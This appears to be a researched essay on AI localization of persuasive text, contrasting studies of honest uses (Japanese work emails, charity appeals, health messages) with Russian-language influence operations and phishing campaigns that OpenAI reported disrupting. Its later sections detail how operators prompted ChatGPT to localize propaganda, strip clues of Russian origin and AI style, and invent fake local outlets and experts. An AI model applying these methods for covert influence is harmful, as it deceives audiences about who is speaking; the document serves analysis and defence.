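# Cultural localization of persuasive content by AI: honest uses, propaganda and scams

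## What cultural localization is and why it has two uses

Cultural localization means adapting a message's idiom, tone, form of address, references and appeals to an audience, beyond translating its words. Companies, charities and health ministries have long paid people to do it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do it in seconds and in dozens of languages. Localization is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A clinic can use it to reach immigrants who ignore its English leaflets. A government can use it in a covert influence operation, which tries to shift opinion or politics while hiding who runs it or why. A fraudster can use it to pose as the bank of someone in another country.

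### Translation, localization, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose an American dental practice texts its patients: "Hey Anna! Don't drop the ball: book your checkup by 10/12 and keep that winning smile!" A literal translation changes only the language. A German patient would find the first-name greeting too familiar from a stranger and the ball idiom confusing, and she would probably read the deadline as 10 December. A localized version might read, in German: "Dear Ms Weber, please remember your yearly checkup. An appointment by 12 October also keeps your *Bonusheft* up to date." The *Bonusheft* is a booklet in which German patients with public insurance record their checkups to earn a larger subsidy if they later need crowns or dentures.

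| What changes | American message | German version |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom | "Don't drop the ball" | A plain "please remember" |
| Register | Breezy, with exclamation marks | Polite and sober |
| Form of address | "Hey Anna" | "Frau Weber", with the formal *Sie* |
| References | The "winning smile" of American advertising | The *Bonusheft* |
| Values appealed to | Looking good | Prudence, and saving money |
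| Format | 10/12 | 12.10. |

The audience can be much narrower than a nation. For example, a practice next to a Berlin university might well keep the first name and use the informal *du*.

Both versions are persuasion, meaning any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, but neither is manipulation, which is persuasion that works by bypassing or misleading a person's reasoning. If the practice added "only two appointments left" when its diary was half empty, it would be manipulating Anna, whether the message was in English or German and whether or not it mentioned the *Bonusheft*.

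*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws the line in a similar place. It defines rational persuasion as having transparent goals and offering facts and reasons that the other person can examine, while manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information to get round that examination. It holds that manipulation always does harm as a process, but that harm in its outcome depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. It seems to follow that a message containing only true sentences can still manipulate if a government employee abroad signs it as a worried local mother, because readers weigh words partly by who is speaking. The lie is the false signature, which localization makes easier to believe.

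### The language barrier before language models

Posing as a local to persuade people in another country used to require writers who could pass as locals, and such writers were scarce. The best-documented case is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg that ran thousands of fake social media accounts, many of them posing as Americans. Fortune (2018) relayed the account of Mindiyarov, a former employee who worked there in late 2014 and early 2015 alongside 300 to 400 others. He spoke English, so he got the chance to move to the department that targeted Americans on Facebook, but he failed the entrance test "because you had to know English perfectly".

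Those who passed did not know it perfectly either. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", and a Russian question keeps the word order of a statement. Both habits showed in the agency's English. *#TrollTracker* (2018), a guide from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, collected examples from accounts already known to be Russian. One wanted "to stop the Islamophobia", and another asked, "Why our government doesn't send us some help?!" The guide treats such mistakes only as indications. Speakers of Polish or Latvian make some of the same ones, and a prankster can fake them.

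Boyd, Spangher and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the Internet Research Agency's Social Media Operations*, looked for statistical signs of foreignness in the tweets of 969 of the agency's English-language Twitter accounts and 1,078 ordinary ones. They removed retweets and represented the remaining tweets by their parts of speech and the short sequences these form. They then used a classifier to tell the two groups apart, repeatedly removing the features that differed between them. If both groups had come from one population, the classifier's accuracy should have fallen to chance, as it did when the researchers compared ordinary accounts with each other. The agency's accounts remained distinguishable, which the researchers took as a sign of non-native writers.

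That is plausible, though the test does not quite establish it. In a follow-up analysis, one of the strongest differences was in the use of interjections, a class that included emoji. They made up about 4% of the ordinary accounts' text and under 1% of the agency's. People paid to post about politics may use fewer emoji than people chatting with friends, whatever their native language. The researchers left tracing the grammatical differences to Russian for later work. They also found clues unrelated to language. The agency launched most of its Facebook advertisements during St Petersburg office hours and paid for a substantial share of them in roubles.

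Ordinary readers seem to have missed most of these errors. According to the NZ Herald, Americans who dealt with the agency's staff online did not suspect them, and a former employee, Lyudmila Savchuk, recalled that "the first order of business was not to be unmasked". Perhaps the errors mattered more to investigators, who were already suspicious and read hundreds of posts, than to someone scrolling past one.

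Operators, the people or groups running a campaign or scam, still worried about the errors. In November 2018 Facebook removed 99 Instagram accounts, 36 Facebook accounts and six pages that it thought might have links to the agency. A second *#TrollTracker* article from DFRLab (2018) found familiar errors in their surviving content ("Keep up a great work"), but also a great deal of text copied from real Americans. Copying made the suspected trolls sound more local and gave them fewer chances to make revealing mistakes. *The IRACopyPasta Campaign* (2019), from the social network analysis company Graphika, described 50 Instagram accounts, again with some links to the agency, that took most of their longer texts from Americans' viral posts.

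Other operations linked to the agency hired writers. *IRA Again* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) describes one that employed activists in Ghana. The next, a false news site called PeaceData, recruited freelance journalists who apparently did not know whom they were working for. It published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic, some original and some copied. Paying for native text made language errors less likely, but it added wages and delays, and it created witnesses who could describe how the operation worked. Some errors still got through. The site's editors ran one copied article under a headline about calls to "reduse" emissions, and Graphika later reported mistakes typical of Russian speakers both on PeaceData and on a second site that tried to hire freelancers.

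Fraud prevention relied on the same barrier. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. NCSC's *Cyber Security*, a guide for small charities from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that many such scams come from overseas and often contain poor spelling, grammar and punctuation. CISA's *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, from the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, explained that reputable institutions have staff who proofread what they send to customers. A card that CISA (2021) issued the year before ChatGPT appeared included misspelling and poor grammar in its short list of signs of phishing.

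Both agencies have since changed their advice. CISA's *Recognize and Report Phishing* calls bad grammar a sign that "used to be" common and tells readers that AI can now produce emails without mistakes. NCSC's *How To Spot A Scam* also says that scams were once easier to spot. The British government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign keeps spelling mistakes on its checklist but adds a warning about AI. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) explains that foreign criminals use AI translation to limit errors in messages to American victims. Officials have evidently lost confidence in language errors as a clue, but these warnings give no figures on how many more people now fall for the messages.

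Some fraudsters may have wanted the mistakes. *The clever reason scammers can't spell* (University of St Andrews IT Services, 2019) reports this argument from Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but answering each reply takes somebody's time, and most people who reply to a believable email will see through the scheme before they pay. A ridiculous email puts those people off at the start and leaves only the most gullible. If Herley is right, cleaner text would bring such a scammer more conversations but not much more money. The argument weakens once software can hold the conversations too.

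### How a model localizes

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, including Nigerian football forums, German insurance letters and Japanese business emails. To predict well, it has to learn which phrases go with which writers and readers. It learns from the insurance letters, for example, to address customers with the formal *Sie*, without anyone programming in that rule. Naming an audience in the prompt, such as retired teachers in Bavaria, makes wording typical of that audience more likely in the answer. The user can strengthen this effect by pasting in samples of the audience's own writing or asking for a less stiff second draft. Where a community has written little online, the model has less to imitate and may fall back on stereotypes or on phrases that sound translated from English.

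Requests for localization can be very small. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that drafted phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities. The operators asked the model to adjust the tone, swap in regional terms and add references to particular institutions. But they left implausible contact details in the signature blocks, a sign that the emails were fake despite the regional vocabulary.

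### Three effects that need separate evidence

Localization might help a foreign persuader by lowering the cost of each message, making its foreign origin harder to see, or making it more convincing to readers. Discussions of AI propaganda often confuse these effects, and the cases above show why that is a mistake.

OpenAI judged that the operators of the phishing accounts mainly sought small gains in efficiency in work they were already doing, and that they valued speed and localization more than new methods of attack. Even if AI saved them time, that does not show whether a professor in Taipei believed the email was local, or acted on it.

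The copied Instagram posts come close to a natural experiment on using localization to hide origin. Americans had written the text, so its language could not give the operators away. Yet the copies typically drew orders of magnitude fewer likes than the Americans they imitated. Freelancers wrote PeaceData's English-language articles, but its English-language Facebook page had only 198 likes when Facebook removed it. (The Arabic page had 14,000, but more than 9,600 of them were on a single post and looked fake.) By contrast, about 1.25 million people followed at least one of the accounts removed in November 2018, which had made mistakes such as "Keep up a great work". The comparison is rough because PeaceData's pages were a few months old and the operators of the Instagram accounts put secrecy ahead of growth. Still, native prose was clearly not enough to win an audience, and the accounts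 removed in November 2018 had a large one despite their faulty English. Native prose also did not keep PeaceData hidden, since American law enforcement tipped off Facebook about the network's activity elsewhere.

Likes and followers measure reach. Measuring persuasion requires comparing the beliefs or actions of people who saw a message with those of people who did not. Akbulut and colleagues did this with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and the model they tested shifted some beliefs and behaviour without pretending to be a local. The results differed between the countries. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how well it persuaded, so counting suspicious features in a text is a poor way to estimate its effect. Counting local features may be no better. Earlier studies reviewed by Akbulut and colleagues disagree on how much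 tailoring a message to the individual reader helps, with one finding a significant gain and another only a small one. Fitting a message to a culture is a different task, but a better fit does not necessarily make the message more persuasive.

The Breakout Scale is a common measure of an operation's reach. Ben Nimmo devised it in 2020 while at Graphika, before he joined OpenAI. *The Breakout Scale* puts an operation in Category One if it stays within one community on one platform, in Category Two if it spreads to either several communities or several platforms, and in Category Three if it spreads to several of both. An operation reaches Category Four if mainstream media cover it, Category Five if celebrities or politicians amplify it, and Category Six if it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

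Brookings, the research institute that published the scale, presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. An operation's category therefore does not show whether it changed anyone's mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but fits poorly where wide exposure is unnecessary. For example, a fake neighbour who befriends ten people might persuade all of them while the operation stays in Category One.

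### Why the text rarely settles who is honest

Anna's reminder could come from her dentist or from someone who wants her card number, and the wording might be identical. In the copied Instagram posts, a sentence that was sincere when an American activist wrote it became deceptive when an operator in Russia reposted it unchanged under an invented American identity. Legality also depends on more than the text, and the FBI notes that creating or distributing synthetic content is not in itself illegal.

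A model's developer has the same difficulty when judging requests. A request to make a paragraph sound as if a nurse in Leeds had written it could come from a hospital's press office, a novelist or a swindler, and OpenAI puts much translation work in a "gray zone" for this reason. Most requests don't reveal their purpose, though some do, such as one for fifty invented voters who all admire the same minister. Someone adapting an English email for a Japanese client, a use that researchers have studied, may ask for almost the same changes as the phishing operators did, such as a softer tone, the local term and the right institution.

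## Honest use: adapting emails, charity appeals and health messages

An American employee who asks a Japanese manager for two more days to finish a report has to persuade across cultures. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) studied five messages of this kind, which American employees of a large technology company wrote as fictional emails to a supervisor. One asks for a deadline extension, and the others decline a work event outside office hours, dispute an unrealistic timeline, apologize for sending wrong data and give thanks for an approval. The researchers had GPT-4.5, at the time OpenAI's best model for writing, translate each email into Japanese in three ways.

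### One email, three prompts

The translate-only prompt was a single sentence: "Please translate the following email to Japanese." The audience prompt instructed the model to act as a translator versed in Japanese business etiquette and to use a polite tone that would sound natural at work. It also specified that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor. The etiquette prompt contained all of that plus a description of Japanese conventions, such as addressing a superior by surname and job title, opening and closing with set phrases, using honorific language (*keigo*) throughout and avoiding direct refusals.

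In the deadline email, the sender asks for two more days because a dashboard she relies on is out of date. She says a colleague has promised to update it within 24 hours, apologizes for any inconvenience and promises to learn the update schedule. In the table, she has the invented name Emily Clark, and her manager is Kenji Sato, a section chief (*kachō*). The table shows how the forms of address that the researchers found would apply to this pair, then gives counts of certain phrases across all five emails.

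| | English original | Translate-only prompt | Audience prompt | Etiquette prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Kenji | Kenji-san | Sato-san | Sato-kachō |
| Signature | Emily | Emily | Clark | Emily Clark |
| Phrases that presume agreement, such as thanks in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Intensifiers, mostly of thanks or apology in the Japanese | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecating phrases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

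The etiquette version of the deadline email also contains a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". In her English original, Emily blamed only the dashboard. Japanese readers may take the phrase as routine modesty, and the researchers treat it as a sign of successful adaptation. But if Emily cannot read Japanese, she has accepted blame in writing without knowing it. Someone adapting a medical complaint or a letter about a disputed bill would want to know about such a change.

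Even the translate-only prompt did some localizing. The English emails contain 19 phrases framed around the writer as "I", and none survived in the plain translations, because Japanese usually drops the pronoun. By contrast, the requests became hardly any less direct under any of the prompts, although the etiquette prompt pointed out that Japanese communication is often indirect. The model readily changed names, honorifics and apologies, and mostly left the shape of the request alone. (With only five emails, a phrase or two either way changes these counts noticeably.)

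### What Japanese readers made of the emails

Tenzer and colleagues next asked 50 native Japanese speakers, recruited online, to rate all fifteen translations on seven-point scales. Three questions covered whether the politeness, directness and formality suited the situation. Five more covered how willing the reader would be to go along with the email.

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
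|---|---|---|
| Translate-only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Telling the model who would read the email produced about two-thirds of the total gain in appropriateness, and the further gain from the etiquette rules was too small to distinguish from chance. Willingness to comply rose less, and only the 0.23-point difference between the etiquette and translate-only prompts was statistically clear. Plain translation had already scored well above the midpoint of four, so there was little to improve.

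The readers only stated intentions, and their answers were averaged across emails that included the thank-you note, which asks for almost nothing, and the request for more time. The researchers included no email by a Japanese employee for comparison and did not ask whether the sender seemed foreign. The study therefore supports a modest gain in how acceptable a message is, and perhaps in how persuasive it is, but does not show whether the model hid the writer's origin. The researchers also tested only one model, and newer ones may need less prompting.

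### Charity appeals in English and Spanish

An office worker writes to a few people she knows. A charity writes to thousands of strangers, and it can count the money. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, measured real donations to the World Wildlife Fund (WWF), though with a much weaker model. They hired people in writing-related jobs to produce advertisements of at least 70 words and offered bonuses for the most persuasive. Some wrote in one language without help. Bilingual writers produced one advertisement in English and one in Spanish with an assistant that ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a single graphics card. (The paper gives the number of writers as 48, but its four groups of 16 add up to 64.)

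The researchers then gave 720 people living in the United States £1.50 each and showed each person one text. The text was either WWF's own mission statement in English or an advertisement written by a person, by a person with the assistant, or by the model alone. Native English speakers read English texts and native Spanish speakers read Spanish ones. Each reader decided how much of the money to give away.

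They gave 72p on average, with no significant difference between the texts. The plain mission statement raised about as much as the texts written to persuade. Among those who read English advertisements by unaided writers, 31% gave nothing, compared with 16% of those who read the mission statement, but that difference could easily be chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

Charities may be able to spend less on writing appeals, since a small model that anyone can download produced appeals in two languages that raised about as much as those of paid writers. The experiment cannot show whether localization itself raises donations, because nobody read a literal translation of an English advertisement for comparison. Any advantage would also have been hard to find, because wording seemed to have little effect on donations.

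Readers could not tell whether a person or AI had written the text. Even when AI had played no part, about 57% thought it was the author. Their beliefs were still correlated with their donations. Spanish-speaking women who thought AI wrote the text gave 73p on average, compared with 94p among those who thought a person did, and 23% of them gave nothing, compared with 6%. The researchers found no such gap among English speakers. They did not assign these beliefs at random, so disliking an advertisement may have led some women both to suspect AI and to give less. But if the suspicion itself reduces giving, a charity could lose donations by seeming to use AI even when it doesn't.

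### What cultural adaptation adds when people do it

Advertisers and health workers were adapting messages to cultures long before language models existed. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, estimate the benefit. They usually report a correlation, *r*, between receiving the adapted version and being persuaded, where zero means that adaptation made no difference.

*Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication* (Huang and Shen, 2016) combined 58 comparisons with 30,006 participants and found an effect of *r* = .12 for culturally tailored cancer messages. This means that a randomly chosen person who read a tailored message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who read an untailored one about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. The etiquette prompt's effect on willingness to comply, about a quarter of a standard deviation,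 is in the same range, although averaging each reader's ratings over five emails probably makes it look larger than it is.

Messages that drew on a group's values, norms and religious beliefs worked significantly better than messages adapted only in surface features such as language, diet and risk statistics. *Being targeted* (2022) links the effect of cultural value appeals in disease prevention to how relevant readers find the message and how much they argue against it. If that is right, a model that changes greetings and place names but not the argument will get only part of the benefit of tailoring.

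The usual reference on adapting advertisements to cultural values, such as independence in one country and family harmony in another, is a 2009 meta-analysis by Hornikx and O'Keefe. According to *The effectiveness of adapting advertising appeals to cultural values* (Janssen, 2019), it showed that people found adapted appeals more persuasive and liked them better, especially when the appeals concerned individualism or collectivism. The average effect was small (*r* below .10), and there was no effect in Europe. Janssen suggested that Europeans hold both a national and a European identity, so an advertisement may need to bring the national one to mind before adaptation can work. *Adapting advertising appeals* (Janssen and Hornikx, 2019) tested this on Dutch participants with material from a study that had found very strong effects in China and the United States. Adaptation changed neither liking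 nor persuasion, even when participants first had to think actively about the advertisement.

The benefit is also unreliable where it does exist. This is the conclusion of *Cultural Value Adaptation in Advertising is Effective, But Not Dependable* (2023), a meta-analysis of 25 years of experiments. Other persuasive techniques have the same problem. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story, and found a typical average effect of about *r* = .10. Their prediction intervals, the ranges in which the result of another similar study would probably fall, ran from negative to positive, so the version that works better on average can do worse in a particular campaign.

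Small effects can be worthwhile in public health. *Does tailoring matter?*, a meta-analysis of 57 studies of printed health materials tailored to their readers, found *r* = .074 for changes in behaviour. If 20 in 100 people act on a standard leaflet, an effect of that size would raise that to about 25, or several hundred more people for every 10,000 leaflets. A language model lets a health service draft ten versions for little more than the price of one. Any of the ten might do worse than the original, so the service would be wise to test them on a few readers first.

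Health researchers have begun to use AI to draft tailored messages. *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* (2026) concerns advertisements meant to interest Somali American adolescents in prevention programmes. It argues for tailoring to both age and culture, because earlier research found messages more effective when they matched several of a reader's characteristics. For instance, earlier programmes for adolescents named skills after popular hip-hop songs and stressed the importance of family. This research supports tailoring but does not establish how well AI does it.

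### Stereotypes, wrong register and shifting values

A model writing for Nigerian or Japanese readers needs some representation of their values, and that representation may be poor. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. In one, a newly married woman's husband and both their families want her to give up her career. The prompts were in English or the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then compared the scores with each country's answers to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey.

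The advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey suggested. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, however, the advice was 0.43 points too collectivist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

The figures for Japan and Nigeria are less reliable than they look. Four of the ten dilemmas are scored against survey results on divorce or religion, and Japan's rescaled survey score is 5.00 on both. No advice can score above 5, so almost any advice to a Japanese user on those four dilemmas would count as too collectivist. Nigeria's survey scores on the same four are 1.00 or 1.09, which means almost any advice to a Nigerian user would count as too individualist. The scoring models were also given each user's country and may have applied stereotypes of their own.

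Comparing one model's answers in different languages avoids the rescaling problem. When the user named a country, Claude's advice was more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no significant difference. The shifts for Claude and Gemini were only about 0.14 points and might not remain significant after correcting for testing three models. Naming the country sometimes had a larger effect. Answers in Spanish averaged 4.05 when the user named no country and 3.52 when the user claimed to be from Mexico. These tests measured advice rather than persuasive writing, and the foreign-language prompts came from Google Translate. Still, a health ministry that uses a model to adapt a leaflet into nine languages should check whether some versions urge personal choice and others family duty.

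Making a model more culturally specific can build in stereotypes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information*, had models debate social questions in the roles of people from eight countries. Reminding the models of their roles at every turn raised the share of remarks with concrete support from 3.9% to 23.4%. But the system also checked whether each remark conflicted with "the typical perspectives of the country" and, if so, had the model revise it. A model playing a devout German who thinks people rely too much on science might have to revise that view. No real audience read the debates, so the study doesn't show whether the richer arguments were more convincing.

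Mistakes of register are easier to catch, at least for someone who speaks the language. GPT-4.5, for example, had a subordinate address a Japanese supervisor by first name. In the simulated debates, switching the speakers into their native languages without extra checks cut the fluency rating from 2.8 to 2.2 out of 3. Adding role reminders and a language check brought it back to about 2.8.

### Who would lose from restrictions

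Without AI localization, a large company could go back to paying translators, but a small charity that wants to explain vaccination in Twi, a language of Ghana, might not find one it could afford. The charity may have to choose between a machine draft that a volunteer corrects and no Twi leaflet at all. Migrants writing to a landlord or an employer are in a similar position, because few people can hire a translator for every letter.

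How much these users would lose depends on how well the tools work for them. Tenzer and colleagues expect that naming the audience will be enough only where the training data already cover the language and culture well. Elsewhere, users would have to spell out the conventions or wait for better models. The people with the fewest alternatives therefore probably benefit least from the technology now, and much of what they would lose is the benefit of future improvements.

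Bad output in one language can also make people use an AI assistant less in another. In the charity experiment, writers who began in Spanish used the assistant's drafting feature 10 times when they switched to English, compared with 28 times for those who began in English, although the English assistant was the same. Biswas and colleagues warn that such reactions could widen the gap between countries whose languages the models handle well and other countries. Spanish is one of the better-supported languages, so speakers of less-supported languages such as Twi may have more reason to stop using the assistant.

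A restriction's design would determine who it affects. A rule against naming a target audience in prompts would ban the instruction that produced most of the Japanese emails' gain in appropriateness. Blocking persuasive writing in languages where models are worse at refusing harmful requests would affect many of the communities that have few translators. A state-backed operator could hire native writers instead, as PeaceData did, but a village clinic could not. However, a model that helps a clinic write good Twi also helps foreign fraudsters do so, and people who have rarely received a convincing scam in their own language may have had little practice in spotting one.

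## Russian campaigns for African, Latin American and European audiences

Between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI reported on six covert influence operations whose users wrote to ChatGPT wholly or partly in Russian. It banned the accounts in each case. The operations targeted audiences in countries including Argentina, Ghana and Germany. Researchers who studied the Internet Research Agency had mostly worked from finished posts, but OpenAI could also read the prompts, so it could compare what an operator asked for, what the model wrote and what eventually appeared online.

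### French videos from Russian scripts

The operators of "Stop News" used ChatGPT for several steps of video production. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), they worked in Russia, apparently for a marketing company, and had resumed the campaign after OpenAI first exposed it in 2024. They typically pasted in a long Russian text and asked for a video script, then had the model translate the script into French and write a description and hashtags to help people find the video. For the most elaborate videos, they split the Russian script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a matching prompt for each, apparently to paste into another company's video generator. They posted the finished videos on YouTube and TikTok, where an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia's role in Africa and criticized France and the United States.

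The operators turned to French only after fixing the argument and the order of the scenes in Russian, so African viewers probably got something close to a literal translation over footage of Africa. OpenAI mentions no request to adapt the French to a particular country, such as Mali or Senegal. The same people used ChatGPT to advertise unlicensed online gambling, so they may have cared more about delivering videos to a client than about how the videos sounded to a viewer in Bamako.

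### Posing as Argentinians, writing for Africans

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers three more operations. One of them, "Trolling Stone", defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom the Argentinian authorities had arrested as the alleged leader of a cult. Its operators worked from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, whom OpenAI connected to a for-hire business, prompted in English, and the others mainly in Russian. The output was in Argentinian Spanish, which differs from the Spanish of Madrid. For example, it uses *vos* rather than *tú* for "you", with different verb forms.

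The group published short items of general news on Facebook pages posing as Argentinian news outlets, and mixed in articles about the Rudnev case that it had translated from Russian. Other users generated comments to go underneath, so that the pages would look like local papers with local readers. *Rolling Stone Argentina* had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru", and fake commenters complained about its coverage under the magazine's posts about music. Some of them linked to an article that appeared to refute the magazine. The article carried the byline of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, but a Russian-speaking user had edited it in ChatGPT the day before it was published.

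Members of the group also used the model to understand one another. One Russian speaker asked it to translate into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan, instructions on how many posts to publish each day and how to make the fake accounts look convincing. A campaign in Argentinian Spanish may therefore no longer need staff who speak it, or who even share a language, although some of the people in Uruguay and Argentina may well have spoken Spanish. The campaign's Spanish was more convincing than its disguise. One page, *El Horizonte*, gave an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook's information panel listed its managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

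The user behind "No Bell" probably worked in Russia. They prompted mainly in English but sometimes pasted in Russian edits and feedback that they attributed to their manager. ChatGPT produced long articles about African politics, which ran on news websites in several African countries, and posts for Facebook pages that posed as outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. The content was localized mostly through its choice of subjects. Articles accused Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, of using a South African subsidiary to get around export controls, and some prompts dealt with court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. Some of the content had a target outside Africa. The user said that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonize Donald Trump's team.

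Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database, and the photograph published as his also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. South Africa's *Sunday Independent* was among the papers that ran his work. An editor in Johannesburg had no reason to expect a Norwegian-trained analyst to sound South African, so a foreign expert was much easier for the model to invent than a convincing local.

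### English without a Russian accent

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign whose operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian for social media comments, mostly in English, and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They seem to have cared more about hiding their origin than about sounding local. The comments appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Most of them promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel and a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called *Lahme Ente* ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government.

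The institute drew most of its credibility from other people's work and names. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The website credited a paper from the Migration Policy Institute, an American research body, to an Australian professor of food science. Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that the website listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Some real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

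### What the surviving mistakes reveal

The articles on the Burke Institute's website did not come from ChatGPT. One article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and Germans use *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, for an alliance of parties whose colours are red, yellow and green. OpenAI concluded that the phrase was probably a machine translation from a Slavic original. The software may have treated the capitalized word as a name and left it untranslated. The phrase is grammatical but does not convey the reference, and correcting it takes an editor or a model that can supply the name readers use for the coalition.

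Another passage on the site says that Germany "needs real military sovereignty" and then that "she needs politicians" loyal to the German people. The switch from "it" to "she" would fit a text first written in Russian, because the Russian name for Germany is feminine. This is weak evidence on its own, since English writers also used to call countries "she".

The operators also made a profile picture for American Observer, a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet. Its bio promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". "Unhackneyed" is a real word, but few Americans would use it to advertise a news channel, and OpenAI called "hazzy" mysterious. OpenAI did not attribute the bio to ChatGPT, and the operators apparently did not ask ChatGPT to check the English, which would probably have caught both words.

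A caption in a "Stop News" video used *ces* ("these") where it needed *ses* ("his", "her" or "its"). ChatGPT's written translation had the correct word, so the mistake was introduced later. Because the two words sound alike, OpenAI inferred that the caption came from a transcript of the soundtrack and that nobody with French skills had proofread it. French people confuse these words too, so the mistake would reveal almost nothing about the video's origin if OpenAI couldn't compare the caption with the correct translation.

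The operators of "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" tried to hide signs of AI writing as well as their own nationality. Many readers treat the em-dash, a long dash common in ChatGPT's prose, as one such sign. The "No Bell" user sometimes asked for text without em-dashes, and one article on a Ghanaian news site appeared with garbled text, apparently because its dashes had been removed. Someone also removed the dashes from a "Trolling Stone" article.

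These mistakes appeared where operators used another tool, or none, and where nobody competent read the result. OpenAI traced none of them to ChatGPT's own writing. An operator who ran every caption and bio through a current model would make fewer such mistakes, so investigators may have to rely more on other clues, such as the location of a page's managers or the page's earlier names. One "No Bell" page, Kenya Watchtower, was originally called "Farmtown5".

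### One batch of tweets, six accounts

Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that AI gave operators more volume and better translations but did not solve their main problem, distribution. He told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), that without a credible way to put content in front of people, "you're going to struggle getting it across".

The users behind the operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food" had links to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. They usually prompted in Russian and generated posts in Russian, English and Spanish, some for Rybar's own accounts and some for accounts with no declared connection to it. Once, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, on an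 account with more than 600,000 followers.

OpenAI concluded that the size of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. The figures are mostly consistent with this. The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The larger account got one view for every four followers, compared with one for every fifteen for the smaller account. Other causes could explain this remaining three- to fourfold difference, such as the time of posting, shares by other users or the wording, since the six tweets were not identical.

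The comparison can't show whether better text would have helped, because the tweets came from the same model and prompt and were probably similar in quality. To measure the effect of quality, someone would have to randomly assign some accounts to post a clumsy literal translation and others to post a polished version. Views are also a poor measure of quality, because a reader who finds the English odd and scrolls on still counts as a view. Good English may also have helped the larger account gain its followers in the first place. Still, fluent propaganda can go almost unread, as the tweet with 57 views did.

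### Hired researchers and a school hoax

"Dark Clark", which targeted Latin America, is the most successful operation that OpenAI has reported disrupting. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes it together with an Iranian campaign. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But they mostly used the model to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

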